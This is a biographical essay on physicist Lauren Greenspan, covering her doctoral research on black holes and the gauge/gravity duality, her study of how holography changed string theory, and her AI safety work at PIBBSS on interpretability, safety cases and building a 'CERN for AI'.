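# Lauren Greenspan: from string theory to AI safety research at PIBBSS

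## Doctoral research in Porto on black holes and the gauge/gravity duality

Lauren Greenspan is a theoretical physicist who works on AI safety at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), a non-profit research organisation formerly named PIBBSS. She is known in that field mainly for arguing, in *Is AI Physical?* (2025), that the theories and working habits of physics can help turn the study of AI into a science. A research division at PrincInt is now based on a similar idea, according to the organisation's July 2026 post *Introducing PIRAMID*. Greenspan came to AI safety from string theory, and in *Holography, Application, and String Theory's Changing Nature* (2022) she examined what happened to string theory once other physicists began to borrow from it.

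Greenspan's doctorate was about black holes and what they can reveal about particles. It did not involve AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, or interpretability, the branch of AI safety closest to her current work. The worst cases in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control. Interpretability is research on what a trained neural network computes and how.

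### Strong coupling and the way round it

A field theory describes the world using fields, quantities that have a value at every point of space and time. In a quantum field theory, particles are ripples in those fields. A number called the coupling sets how strongly the particles interact. If it is small, a physicist can start with particles that don't interact and add corrections, each much smaller than the one before. At strong coupling, the corrections stop shrinking and the method fails.

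The failure appears in one of the models that Greenspan studied, which has a critical temperature at which it changes phase, much as water boils. *Thermodynamics of the BMN matrix model at strong coupling* (Costa, Greenspan and colleagues, 2014) quotes a formula for this temperature that earlier physicists had worked out for small values of the coupling g. In rounded figures, and in units of the model's mass, the temperature is 0.076 × (1 + 107g − 51,700g²). At g = 0.001 the two corrections are about +0.11 and −0.05, which is tolerable. At g = 0.01 they are about +1.1 and −5.2, and the formula gives a temperature below absolute zero.

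The gauge/gravity duality, or holography, is a conjecture that certain theories of interacting particles without gravity, called gauge theories, are equivalent to theories of gravity in a space with more dimensions. The theory of the strong nuclear force is also a gauge theory. Both sides of the duality describe the same physics in different variables, so a quantity on one side has a counterpart on the other. This is useful because problems that are hard on one side are easier on the other. When the particles interact strongly and there are very many kinds of them, the gravity side becomes classical and can be described by Einstein's equations with some extra fields. Those equations are still difficult, but a computer can solve them.

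In most examples the gravity side is anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a negatively curved space that behaves rather like a box whose walls are infinitely far away. The particle theory is defined on the boundary of the box. A hot state of the particles corresponds to a black hole of the same temperature inside, and the area of its horizon, the surface of no return, measures the particles' entropy. To change the particle theory, for instance by applying an electric field, a physicist changes the conditions at the boundary and works out how the interior responds.

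Nobody has proved the duality, so physicists test it where they can calculate both sides. Costa and colleagues singled out a series of computer simulations of a model called BFSS, whose variables are large matrices instead of ordinary fields. The simulations reproduced the free energy that black hole physics predicts for the model, including a small correction from quantum gravity. The match is worth taking seriously because no special symmetry could have forced the two answers to agree at the temperatures simulated.

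### The doctorate

Greenspan's project, *Deformed Geometries and the Gauge/Gravity duality*, ran from 1 January 2013 to 2 May 2017 in the MAP-Fis doctoral programme. The Centro de Física do Porto hosted the project, Miguel Costa supervised it, and João Penedones co-supervised it. Portugal's science foundation, the FCT, paid for her fellowship. No public source lists her earlier degrees.

The research plan started from the BFSS simulations. It proposed extending that kind of test to a version of the model with an added mass, studying corrections to the rule that relates a black hole's entropy to its area, and following how a system heats up and settles, which corresponds to a black hole forming on the gravity side. The three papers from these years cover only black holes in equilibrium. Each deforms a well-understood geometry through a condition at the boundary to find the temperature at which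 the dual particle theory changes phase.

### A critical temperature for a matrix model

The first paper, from November 2014, is about the BMN matrix model. Greenspan wrote it with Costa, Penedones and Jorge Santos, then at Stanford and Cambridge. The model adds a mass, μ, to the BFSS model. It has time but no space, and its variables are N-by-N matrices, with N large. The mass fixes a defect in BFSS, whose matrices can spread out without limit without needing extra energy, so that strictly speaking BFSS has no thermal equilibrium to study.

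When the BMN model is hot, roughly all N² matrix entries contribute to its free energy, the quantity that determines which phase a system is in at a given temperature. Physicists call this the deconfined phase, by analogy with quarks, which escape from protons and neutrons at very high temperatures. When the model is cold, it is in the confined phase, and its free energy no longer grows with N. The perturbative formula above gives the transition point at weak coupling, and Costa and colleagues wanted to find it at very strong coupling.

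The group started at very high temperature, where the mass hardly matters and the dual black hole has an exact formula, with a horizon that includes a round eight-dimensional sphere. As the temperature falls, the mass matters more. On the gravity side, this corresponds to a stronger extra field at the boundary, which squashes the sphere. Nobody can solve the resulting equations by hand, so the group solved them numerically for ten unknown functions of two coordinates. They used about seventy digits of precision because the functions differed so much in size.

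The group calculated the entropy from the horizon area, and the free energy from the entropy. The deconfined phase is favoured as long as the black hole's free energy is negative, and the free energy crosses zero at a temperature of 0.105905μ. With no coupling, the transition happens at about 0.076μ, so by this reckoning strong interactions raise the transition temperature by about 40 per cent. The numerical work looks very solid. The group checked it against identities that relate conditions at the horizon to conditions infinitely far away, and the solutions satisfied them to about one part in a hundred million.

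The model's actual transition temperature could be lower than 0.105905μ. Black holes with horizons of other shapes should exist under the same boundary conditions, and one of them might have a lower free energy as the temperature drops. The group had constructed only the one they expected to have the lowest free energy at high temperatures. A single black hole with negative free energy is enough to put the model in its deconfined phase, so 0.105905μ is still an upper bound if the duality holds.

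Costa and colleagues partly wanted to give people who run simulations a prediction to test. A transition had already appeared in a preliminary simulation at a temperature of μ/3, about three times the predicted value, for g somewhere between 0.03 and 0.045. Both findings can be true only if the critical temperature rises and then falls again as the coupling grows. Costa and colleagues did not consider this a contradiction, but they asked for a more systematic simulation. Later work on the model includes *Non-perturbative phase structure of the bosonic BMN matrix model* (2022), which studies a version without the matter-like half of the variables and cites their paper.

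### A black hole in an electric field

*Polarised Black Holes in AdS* (Costa, Greenspan and colleagues, 2015) begins with the question of what happens to an uncharged black hole in an electric field. Greenspan wrote it with Miguel Oliveira and her three co-authors from the BMN paper. One would expect the black hole to polarise as a metal ball does, with positive charge gathering on one side and negative charge on the other. An exact solution from the 1970s confirms this in ordinary, nearly flat space, but there the field's energy bends space so much at large distances that the black hole can no longer be described as sitting in a uniform field. In AdS, by contrast, a physicist can fix an electric potential at the boundary and the space keeps its shape far out.

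The calculation is a good one to follow from start to finish, because each step has a meaning on both sides of the duality.

Costa and colleagues began at the boundary, which at any moment is a sphere. They imposed the potential Φ = ℰ cos θ on it, where θ is the angle from the north pole and ℰ is the field strength. The potential is highest at the north pole, zero at the equator and lowest at the south pole. In the particle theory on that sphere, this potential acts as an external field that pulls opposite charges towards opposite poles.

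Near the boundary, the electric potential inside the space has a leading part, the Φ that the physicists chose, and a smaller part that they could not choose. The smaller part depends on the whole solution and encodes how charge spreads over the sphere in the particle theory. To find it, they had to solve Einstein's equations together with the equations of electromagnetism throughout the space. They did this numerically, starting from a known solution and raising ℰ a little at a time.

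Two kinds of interior fit the same boundary. One, which the group call a soliton, has no black hole, only the electric field and the curvature it causes. The other has a black hole in the middle, which polarises as expected, with opposite charges building up in its two hemispheres while its total charge stays at zero. As the field gets stronger, the horizon stretches from pole to pole, then pinches around the equator until it has the outline of a peanut. Below a minimum temperature there are no such black holes, and above it there are two at each temperature, a large one that is thermally stable and a small one that is not.

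The last step is to compare free energies. With no field, the soliton is empty AdS, and it has the lower free energy up to a temperature of 1/π, or about 0.318, in units where the sphere has radius one. Above that temperature, the large black hole has the lower free energy. Stephen Hawking and Don Page had found this transition decades earlier. The new result is that the transition temperature falls as ℰ grows, apparently towards zero for very strong fields.

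On the particle side, the soliton corresponds to a confined phase and the black hole to a deconfined one. An electric field therefore makes the confined phase easier to break apart. The group later explained that this is presumably because the field drives the charged constituents apart, so less heat is needed to free them.

A horizon pinched like a peanut suggests that the black hole might split in two. The group tested a simpler version of that idea and found that adding a pair of tiny, oppositely charged black holes to the soliton would not lower its free energy, at least up to ℰ of about 9. They had no solution with two full-sized black holes, so whether the black hole would split remained an open question.

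A toy model raised a more serious puzzle. Costa and colleagues computed the energy levels of a non-interacting charged particle on the same sphere in the same potential. The lowest level starts at 1/2 and drops as the field grows, because the particle settles near the pole that attracts it. The level reaches zero at ℰ ≈ 1.3868. Beyond that point each extra particle lowers the total energy, so the number of particles grows without limit and the system has no stable state. The theory without interactions therefore has a maximum field, but the black hole calculation, which should describe strong interactions, showed no sign of one. Perhaps the maximum rises with the coupling and becomes infinite. Or perhaps the gravitational theory was too simple, since nobody knew whether gravity and electromagnetism alone are the dual of any particle theory.

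### The maximum field

In *Polarised Black Holes in ABJM*, Costa, Greenspan and colleagues, again including Penedones and Santos, explored the second possibility. The paper appeared in February 2017, three months before the doctorate ended. ABJM is a specific particle theory in two dimensions of space and one of time, and it has a well-established gravitational partner. The group simplified that partner to gravity, one electric field and one scalar field (a field with a size but no direction). The scalar field was the new ingredient, and under the equations it cannot stay at zero once the electric field is on.

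With the scalar included, the soliton exists only up to a maximum field of ℰ = 2.101, where it merges with a second family of solitons that have higher free energy. There are also more black holes, up to four for the same field and temperature, but only the one with the lowest free energy matters for the phase diagram. The black holes stretch a little but no longer pinch at the equator. The transition temperature again starts at 1/π and falls as the field grows. Some black holes still exist above ℰ = 2.101, but the group expected them to be only temporarily stable and thought that, strictly speaking, the theory has no thermal equilibrium there.

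They then computed the same diagram for ABJM with its interactions switched off, which meant adding fermions, the matter-like particles, to the earlier toy model. The fermions' lowest level reaches zero only at ℰ ≈ 2.5183, so the other particles still set the limit, at 1.3868. The transition temperature is about 0.305 without a field, close to the 0.318 from the black hole calculation, and falls to zero at that limit.

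This largely settles the puzzle of 2015. The maximum seems to have been missing because the scalar was left out, and a theory with a known dual has a maximum at both extremes of the coupling. The result is a weaker test of the duality than the BFSS simulations, which compared the two sides at the same strong coupling. Here the particle calculation has no interactions, so the two sides can agree only in general shape. Neither calculation can show how the limit changes from 1.39 to 2.10 as the interactions grow.

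## A study of how string theory changed when other fields used it

In 2017, the year her doctorate ended, Greenspan interviewed Pavel Kovtun, a physicist who had used black holes to calculate how a hot fluid of quarks flows. A year later she interviewed Sean Hartnoll, who had used them to model superconductors. Both had applied the gauge/gravity duality, which string theorists had developed while looking for a quantum theory of gravity. Greenspan examined how such uses were changing string theory in her 2022 paper on holography, which *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* accepted for publication.

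Greenspan says the interest began during her doctorate. She listed New York University (NYU) as her affiliation on the paper and thanked its Gallatin School of Individualized Study, but gave no job title. There is little public information about her post at NYU or what else she did between 2017 and 2022. She got advice on drafts from people in both physics and history, including Matthew Kleban, a string theorist according to NYU Abu Dhabi, and Matthew Stanley, who teaches the history and philosophy of science at Gallatin, according to NYU Humanities.

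The paper belongs to science studies, the field in which historians, sociologists and philosophers examine how scientists work. Greenspan drew on that literature, on conversations with physicists and on her own experience as a self-described "holographer". She asked whether holography is still string theory, whereas earlier scholars had mostly asked whether string theory counts as physics, given that nobody can test it directly, and how it compares with other candidate theories of quantum gravity.

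She thought the older questions did not account for a change in the field. In 2020, for example, Thomas Gilbert and Andrew Loveridge described string theorists as practical, cautious and willing to use many methods, which doesn't fit their reputation for being aloof and unworldly. Greenspan suspected that such studies partly described people who now worked on applications, and she suggested sorting the interviewees by research topic and years in the field. That would be a good way to test her explanation, which is otherwise only a guess.

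### Trading zones

Greenspan's main analytical tool is the trading zone, a term from the historian Peter Galison, whose book *Image and Logic* (1997) is about the cultures of particle physics. In a trading zone, groups with different scientific cultures work together through a shared, limited language. They don't have to agree on what good science is, or even on the purpose of what they are working on.

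*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a later post on AI safety, retells one of Galison's examples. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on radio transmitters. The physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electromagnetic theory, while the engineers saw it as a design problem about inputs and outputs. The engineers gained new tools for designing circuits, and the physicists began thinking in terms of inputs and outputs, which later influenced quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and matter. Scholars call something like the transmitter a boundary object because different groups can work on it together even if it means something different to each of them.

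The shared language can also grow from a short list of jargon into a pidgin, and then into a creole, a full language with its own community. String theory developed this way between physicists and mathematicians. Greenspan later applied the idea to AI safety in *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*.

For the 2022 paper she used a scheme by Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman, who sort trading zones by how willingly the groups cooperate and by how alike they are. Groups that cooperate willingly form a "fractionated" zone if they stay different and an "inter-language" zone if they merge. If one group imposes its terms, the zone is "enforced" when the groups stay different and "subversive" when they become alike.

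In holography, the boundary object is the "dictionary", the set of rules for translating between the two sides of the duality. One rule, for example, matches horizon area to entropy. The groups that use the dictionary already share quantum field theory, so Greenspan thought their deeper differences were in what they value and what they accept as evidence. She also thought physicists have more to lose when these groups meet than a sociologist does when visiting a laboratory, because the physicists' funding and standing depend on whose idea of good physics wins.

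### Two forms and two derivations

The strong form of the duality equates a particle theory with a complete string theory in curved space. If true, it is exact and defines string theory even where the usual approximations fail. The weak form covers only the limit of classical gravity and strongly interacting particles, which Greenspan used in her doctoral papers. Applications rely on this weak form, and someone who uses it to study a metal doesn't need to believe that the world is made of strings. Greenspan agreed with the philosopher Radin Dardashti and his colleagues that the duality is an instrument in such work, and she did not treat its successes there as evidence for string theory.

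Physicists can also arrive at a pair of matching theories in two ways. A top-down derivation starts with a stack of many branes, which are objects in string theory on which strings can end. From close by, the strings attached to the stack behave like the particles of a gauge theory. From far away, the stack is a single heavy object that curves the space around it, much like a black hole. In a suitable limit, each description can be used without the other. Juan Maldacena worked this out for one kind of stack in the late 1990s, and his example is still the standard one. Its great advantage is that both theories are known exactly.

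To build a bottom-up model, a physicist starts with a phenomenon, such as a phase transition. The physicist assumes that the dictionary works, and then puts the fewest ingredients into the gravity side that will reproduce the phenomenon. Often nobody knows exactly which particle theory the gravity side corresponds to.

By this division, Greenspan had done both kinds of work in Porto. Her 2015 paper on polarised black holes was bottom-up, and her 2017 paper on ABJM was top-down. The maximum electric field appeared only in the 2017 paper and is a fair example of what a bottom-up model can leave out.

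### Quarks and gluons

String theory began as an attempt to explain the strong nuclear force, which holds quarks together. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz noticed that an unwanted particle in the theory could be the carrier of gravity, and the field's aims changed. Many particle physicists disliked the result. In 1986 Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow joked that the subject might end up in "schools of divinity". Greenspan sees the use of holography to study quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the modern theory of the strong force, as a return to string theory's original subject.

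The work began in 2001 with Giuseppe Policastro, Dam Thanh Son and Andrei Starinets. They wanted to calculate the viscosity of the quark-gluon plasma, the hot fluid that forms when gold nuclei collide at very high speed. QCD was too hard to solve directly, so they used the particle theory from Maldacena's example, a more symmetrical relative of QCD. On the gravity side, they studied small, slow disturbances near the horizon of a five-dimensional black hole, which correspond to the flow of the fluid. Physicists in the area said that string theorists paid little attention to the work. Some objected that the model wasn't QCD, and others that the calculation wasn't really string theory.

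In 2004 Son and Starinets, now with Kovtun, found a neater formula:

η/s ≥ ħ/(4πk_B)

Here η is the fluid's viscosity, s is its entropy per unit volume, and ħ and k_B are the constants of quantum theory and thermodynamics. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the fluid. Very strongly coupled theories of the right type, with a gravity dual, are exactly at the limit. In 2005 experimenters at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State found that the real plasma is close to this limit, making it a nearly perfect fluid. String theorists then took notice. "Neat fundamental numbers catch people's attention," Kovtun told Greenspan.

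She classed this as a fractionated trading zone. Particle physicists gained a tool for a problem on which they had few others, and string theorists gained an experimental check and a formula general enough to interest them. Neither group had to give up much, because they spoke nearly the same technical language and string theorists had been studying the model since the 1990s. String theorists did have to accept that a calculation about a fluid studied by particle physicists was worth their time. They did so after about three years, once there was a more elegant equation.

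### Superconductors and strange metals

String theory was much harder to introduce into condensed matter physics, the study of materials such as metals. In 2007 Kovtun and Son, with Christopher Herzog and the condensed matter physicist Subir Sachdev, applied the duality to phase transitions in two-dimensional materials. They used the vocabulary of string theory and assumed readers knew how it treats gravity, so many of the people the paper might have helped could not understand it.

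Holographic calculations posed a harder problem than language. They are manageable when N, which sets how many kinds of particle there are, is large. But a large N means an idealised, highly symmetrical system, and condensed matter physicists care about how messy, imperfect materials behave. Even supporters worried about this. In lecture notes from 2012, Jan Zaanen and three colleagues called one section "The Large N Delusion" and asked whether some of the most exciting results were artefacts of assuming a large N. One way round the problem is to trust only results that don't depend on N.

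Most of the models were also bottom-up, so a newcomer had to rely on the dictionary without seeing why it worked. Greenspan compared the average condensed matter theorist to a tourist who knows a few phrases but not the language.

The best opening was a problem the field had not solved. In the 1980s experimenters discovered materials that superconduct, or carry current without resistance, at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. Before they become superconducting, these materials are "strange metals", which the standard theory of metals doesn't seem to describe. High-energy theorists, including Hartnoll, built a holographic model of a superconductor in 2008. In 2010 Hong Liu and four colleagues related strange metals to black holes.

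Liu presented the idea to a wider audience in *Physics Today* in 2012. He said that holography could not describe these metals in microscopic detail, but he offered the black hole as a simple reference system for building intuition. Philip Anderson, a leading condensed matter physicist, objected that the one property Liu had picked out doesn't adequately characterise strange metals, and that others had already explained the properties that do. He also pointed out that the particle theories in the best-known examples of the duality have special symmetry, including sameness at every scale, that real materials generally lack.

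Liu had a good answer to the objection about symmetry, which was that giving a system a temperature already tends to break the symmetry, and holography can handle systems with a temperature. Anderson's other objection is harder to dismiss, although his confidence that the main questions had answers was not widely shared, and Greenspan noted that no theory fully predicts how these superconductors behave. Liu replied that the approach was worth pursuing even if a conventional explanation turned up, and that it might also teach physicists something about quantum gravity. That possibility appeals to string theorists, but Greenspan thought many condensed matter physicists found it vague and irrelevant.

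Condensed matter physicists also had older reasons for resentment. They had spent decades fighting for resources and respect, while some colleagues assumed that anyone with imagination would go into nuclear or high-energy physics. In his memoir, Anderson complained that outsiders in the late 1980s, long before holography arrived, treated the field "as though we were just a bunch of ninnies".

The most helpful step came in 2010, when Sachdev related the holographic description of metals to the lattice Anderson model, which condensed matter physicists already knew and trusted. That work led to the SYK models (named after Sachdev, Jinwu Ye and Alexei Kitaev), which interest both communities. Physicists can solve these models exactly even though they don't know the precise gravity dual. Textbooks followed in 2015 and 2016, and Hartnoll told Greenspan that a few young researchers had grown up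 "fluent in both fields".

Greenspan described the early collaboration as an enforced trading zone, run by a small group whose methods nobody else could check. She thought it had since become fractionated and might be turning into an inter-language zone, with its own students and its own way of speaking. For this to happen, holography had to stop looking like string theory. The 2015 textbook uses the slogan "RG = GR" instead of the duality's usual name. The slogan links general relativity to the renormalization group, a set of methods that condensed matter physicists routinely use to track how the description of a system changes with scale. Greenspan wrote that newcomers could work however they liked, "as long as it's condensed matter".

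### How far the comparison goes

Greenspan concluded that whether holography is string theory depends on where physicists use it. Top-down work still belongs to string theory because its setup requires strings and branes. Bottom-up work requires neither, and physicists who use it in condensed matter have largely adopted that field's goals.

The contrast between the two histories is persuasive, but it's hard to tell which difference between the collaborations caused it. The QCD collaboration had a top-down model, a nearly common language, few competing methods and a quick experimental check. The strange-metal collaboration started with a bottom-up model, a language barrier, several rival theories and no comparable experiment. A top-down derivation seems not to have been enough on its own, since parts of the 2007 paper were top-down and most condensed matter physicists remained sceptical. Experiment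 may have mattered more, as Greenspan thought that particle physicists might have ignored the viscosity result if nobody had been able to test it.

One of Greenspan's own examples also makes the distinction less clear. The success with the plasma led to a more specialised "fluid/gravity" duality, with its own dictionary and uses in several fields. She described this duality as less connected to strings, even though it came out of the collaboration that was supposed to leave string theory's identity intact. The label "enforced" is awkward too, because condensed matter physicists could refuse to take part, and most did.

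The evidence is also somewhat lopsided. Both interviews she cited were with physicists who had helped bring holography into other fields. She also talked to sceptical condensed matter physicists but did not name them, and Anderson's published writing stands in for most of them. Both histories end in some degree of success, so they can't show what makes such a collaboration fail. Greenspan gave no count to support her claim that a large part of the string theory community now works on holography. She recommended fieldwork and a detailed citation analysis as next steps.

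Some of the disagreement is about words. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Christian Ferko distinguished an old textbook definition of string theory from a broader one that includes holography, branes and black holes. Under the broader definition, holography is string theory no matter who uses it. Greenspan wanted a new name for holography, so that other physicists could judge it without holding its origins against it. FirstPrinciples reported, in its introduction to an article called *How string theory lost its strings*, that some physicists now wonder whether to rename string theory itself. A new name might lead physicists to judge holography more fairly, but condensed matter physicists would still need to find out whether a result at large N holds for a real metal.

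## Joining PIBBSS and arguing for basic science in AI safety

Greenspan's earliest known work on AI safety is a small interpretability experiment with Keith Wynroe. It grew out of a project in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Their mentor was the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Their write-up, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, builds on Anthropic's July 2023 update, so it dates from that month or later. No public source gives her reasons for changing field.

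The experiment studied attention heads, the components of a language model that select earlier words in a text and copy information from them. A model sometimes spreads one task over several heads, which researchers call attention head superposition. This makes interpretability harder because researchers can't work out how the model does the task by studying one head at a time. Greenspan and Wynroe wanted to see whether superposition would occur when the right answer depended on two earlier words together.

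They used numbers instead of words. In the sequences that mattered, the last number was 0 and exactly two of the earlier numbers were between 1 and 4. Each of the ten possible pairs had its own arbitrary answer, which the model had to learn. For example, the answer for a 1 and a 4 was 3. A tiny model with two heads learned to get every answer right.

Each head attended to only one of the two numbers, in a fixed order of priority. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's was the reverse. If the pair is 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, so there is no 2 and the pair must be 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, so there is no 1 and the pair must be 4 with 2, 3 or 4. Each head adds weight to its three candidate answers, and only the answer for 3 and 4 gets weight from both.

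A single head with at least four internal dimensions could have done the whole task, and the heads in this model had five. Even so, training led the model to split the work across heads. Greenspan and Wynroe thought real language models might use the same trick in a messier form, but left that for later work.

### PIBBSS and Greenspan's jobs there

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021 because they wanted AI safety researchers to learn from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Ammann stepped down as director in 2024 to join ARIA, a British government research agency. According to her announcement, PIBBSS's *New Executive Team and Board*, Lucas Teixeira took charge of research and shared the leadership with Dušan Nešić, who was already running operations.

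The organisation's best-known programme is a three-month summer fellowship, in which researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology work with an AI safety mentor. It had supported about 50 people by 2024. The 2026 fellowship was in London, paid $4,000 a month and helped with housing. In late 2023 PIBBSS added an affiliate programme for longer projects, which paid $5,000 a month for an initial six months. One affiliate was the neuroscientist Adam Shai, who later founded the research organisation Simplex.

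PIBBSS hired Greenspan, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob and the interpretability researcher Eric Winsor for the summer of 2024 to set technical priorities for its affiliate programme and begin scouting for affiliates. PIBBSS described her at the time as an independent alignment researcher who had been an adjunct professor, an academic adviser and a postdoctoral researcher at NYU. This accounts for part of the period after her doctorate, but PIBBSS gave no dates.

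By March 2025 she was on PIBBSS's horizon scanning team with Vaintrob and Teixeira. The team looked for academic fields that could help AI safety but had contributed little, and for people in those fields who might want to switch. One of its choices was renormalization, which physicists use to track a system across scales. Greenspan introduced the idea on 31 March in *Opportunity Space* (2025), and PIBBSS credited her with writing the longer roadmap.

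The organisation was still called PIBBSS in late July 2025, when it helped with Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a weekend hackathon for physicists. By early January 2026 it was advertising jobs as Principles of Intelligence, although the fellowship kept the old name. Greenspan listed the new name as her affiliation that February in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026).

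She now describes herself as Technical Director at PrincInt, interested in narrowing the gap between theory and practice. Her profile gives no start date, but it uses the organization's new name, so it must date from after July 2025. Vaintrob leads one of the three teams in PIRAMID, the research division that Principles of Intelligence launched in July 2026.

### Why nobody can yet make a strong safety case

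Greenspan wrote *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* with colleagues at PIBBSS, including Teixeira. It dates from about October 2024, according to the log on the Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear regulators already rely on such arguments. In the United States, the designers of a new reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They list the ways an accident could unfold, estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates. For example, if a cooling system fails once in 100 years and its backup independently fails one time in 200, they will fail together about once in 20,000 years. Official guidance covers which methods and assumptions are acceptable and how to deal with uncertainty.

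Engineers can do this because they understand reactors well enough to list the steps and put numbers on them. Nobody can do the same for an advanced AI system. Developers can test how a model behaves, but unless they know why, they can't be confident about situations they haven't tested. Greenspan and her co-authors compared the problem to estimating the risk of a reactor without understanding nuclear physics. They concluded that robust safety cases for very capable, high-risk systems were still hypothetical.

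Clymer and colleagues had already proposed basing AI safety cases on the argument that a model is unable to do serious harm, that its developers can reliably control it, or that it is trustworthy. The argument from inability requires the least theory, since tests can give decent evidence that a weak model is harmless. But it stops working as models improve, so the PIBBSS group's claim is more persuasive in late 2026 than when they published it.

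Their remedy was "use-inspired basic research", a term from Donald Stokes's book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) for research that seeks fundamental understanding with a practical use in view. Louis Pasteur studied microorganisms partly to solve public health problems, and Claude Shannon developed information theory partly because of wartime work on secure communication. In AI safety, the practical use would be a future safety case. A physicist or neuroscientist could take an assumption in the case that nobody knows how to justify and study it by the standards of their own field.

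The group wanted safety cases to be the boundary object in a trading zone, as the radio transmitter was in Galison's wartime example. Applied scientists would build and test safety cases, basic scientists would draw research questions from them, and policymakers would write them into law as standards. The group thought such standards were badly needed, citing SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to rule out "hazardous capabilities" without clearly explaining what those were.

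They also explained why basic research so often fails to reach people working on safety. Some of it is about safety but hard for outsiders to follow, so it needs people to translate it. Their example was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent. Other work is hard to follow and unconnected with safety. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, was like this until people outside the field showed that it could help interpretability. For this kind of work, someone has to find the researchers and teach them about the risks of AI, which is roughly what PIBBSS does.

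The group admitted that using trading zones as a plan was unorthodox, because scholars normally use the idea to analyse existing collaborations. Greenspan had used it that way in her study of holography. That study is a reason for caution about the plan, because string theorists took an interest in the work on hot quark fluids only after an experiment had supported it. Researchers can test a theory of neural networks on today's models fairly quickly, but they can't yet test it on the more advanced systems that the safety cases are meant to cover.

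### Big science from the bottom up

In *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* (January 2025), Greenspan asked how such collaborations could grow large enough for the problem. Big science is research that needs large shared infrastructure, many collaborating groups and government support. She thought AI safety lacked three things it would need to qualify as big science.

One was infrastructure. Greenspan wrote that independent researchers and small organisations were mostly limited to models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, while the large AI companies had most of the equipment and expertise and were becoming more secretive. Her comparison with GPT-2 was slightly too pessimistic even then. Teixeira had worked under one of the creators of NeoX-20B, an openly available model more than ten times as large. Outsiders could get bigger models, but often couldn't afford to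 do much with them, and had little access to the inner workings of the best ones.

The field also had no shared goal. Companies, governments and academics had competing agendas, and the companies had the most influence because they produced the most research. Greenspan acknowledged that the companies often did good work and supported outsiders through fellowships and access programmes, but she worried that this support encouraged outsiders to adopt the companies' framing of the problem. She also didn't think the companies could unite the field, since they were competing with one another.

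The last gap was the lack of a foundational science. AI safety researchers borrowed ideas from physics, neuroscience, mathematics and computer science, but they had no common framework and did not even agree on how to state the problem. Greenspan thought the incentives made this worse. Companies were hiring engineers to extend existing projects, funders wanted results on the latest models, and academics still had to publish in their own disciplines.

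Big science can be top-down, when a government sets the goal, or bottom-up, when scientists pool resources for something no single group could afford and then ask governments to pay. The Human Genome Project was top-down, and some biologists feared it would stifle curiosity. Greenspan's main bottom-up example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It is also her model for AI, because people from many disciplines use it for their own research. A "CERN for AI" would share computers, data and some access to companies' models, and include economists, psychologists and anthropologists.

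Bottom-up projects can also draw opposition. In the 1990s, leading condensed matter physicists told the US Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, would take money from their own field, which they said was more immediately useful. They included Philip Anderson, who later objected to holographic models of strange metals. Greenspan attributed the project's cancellation to this testimony, which probably overstates its effect, since the estimated cost had also more than doubled. Still, she was right that a large AI project would compete with other sciences for money, and that their leaders could be effective opponents.

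Greenspan preferred the bottom-up route because a government might settle on too narrow a goal and discover the mistake too late. But she admitted that if big science came to AI safety at all, it was more likely to be top-down. As a counterexample to her own preference, she cited the British government's AI Security Institute, which is fairly centralised and has clear safety objectives, but whose culture she thought left room for pure research. What a government asks for and how much freedom it gives researchers may matter more than who starts the project.

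She also doubted that academics would mobilise across disciplines, or that they would choose the problems most relevant to safety if they did. Two months later, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on AI and the physical sciences, which led to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025). The workshop's organisers included physicists, chemists, mathematicians and astronomers. According to Digital Watch's *MIT researchers outline future of AI and physical sciences*, participants wanted better computing infrastructure and shared data, which a CERN for AI would also provide. Academics were evidently willing to meet across disciplines, but they were mainly interested in scientific discovery, much as Greenspan had expected.

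She proposed starting with a few basic scientists, applied scientists and policy specialists, who would form a trading zone around one narrow problem, such as a single assumption in a safety case. They would learn enough of each other's language to produce something that outsiders could understand. Neighbouring groups could then coordinate, and the resulting larger groups could do the same. She thought the whole field would be able to mobilise at some "critical mass". In a reply to a reader, she compared this to a phase transition.

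PrincInt has since helped create a few groups of this kind, including two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. It is less clear why many small groups would turn into a large one. Particle physicists had to work together because they all needed the same expensive machine. Most small theory projects in AI safety can carry on separately, so the closest equivalent to that machine is probably access to very large computers and the newest models. Greenspan did not estimate how many groups would be enough. The gap in scale is also large, as in 2024 PIBBSS was seeking $3 million to run for 18 months with about seven technical staff.

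### Objections to a CERN for AI

Greenspan expected funders and governments to object that basic science takes too long. She argued that shared computers and data would prevent groups from duplicating one another's work, and that focused research organisations, which work more like start-ups, could speed up the most promising projects. These measures would make research more efficient once the infrastructure existed, but would do little to shorten the years needed to agree on, fund and build a laboratory.

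The objection is stronger now than in January 2025 because AI has advanced so quickly. In 2024 PIBBSS itself took seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would arrive in about 3 to 15 years, which could be as early as 2027. Eleven months after *Opportunity Space*, Greenspan and colleagues were still proposing a research agenda and calling for coordination, although they believed earlier work was ready to become practical tools. AI can speed up theoretical research, but it also speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

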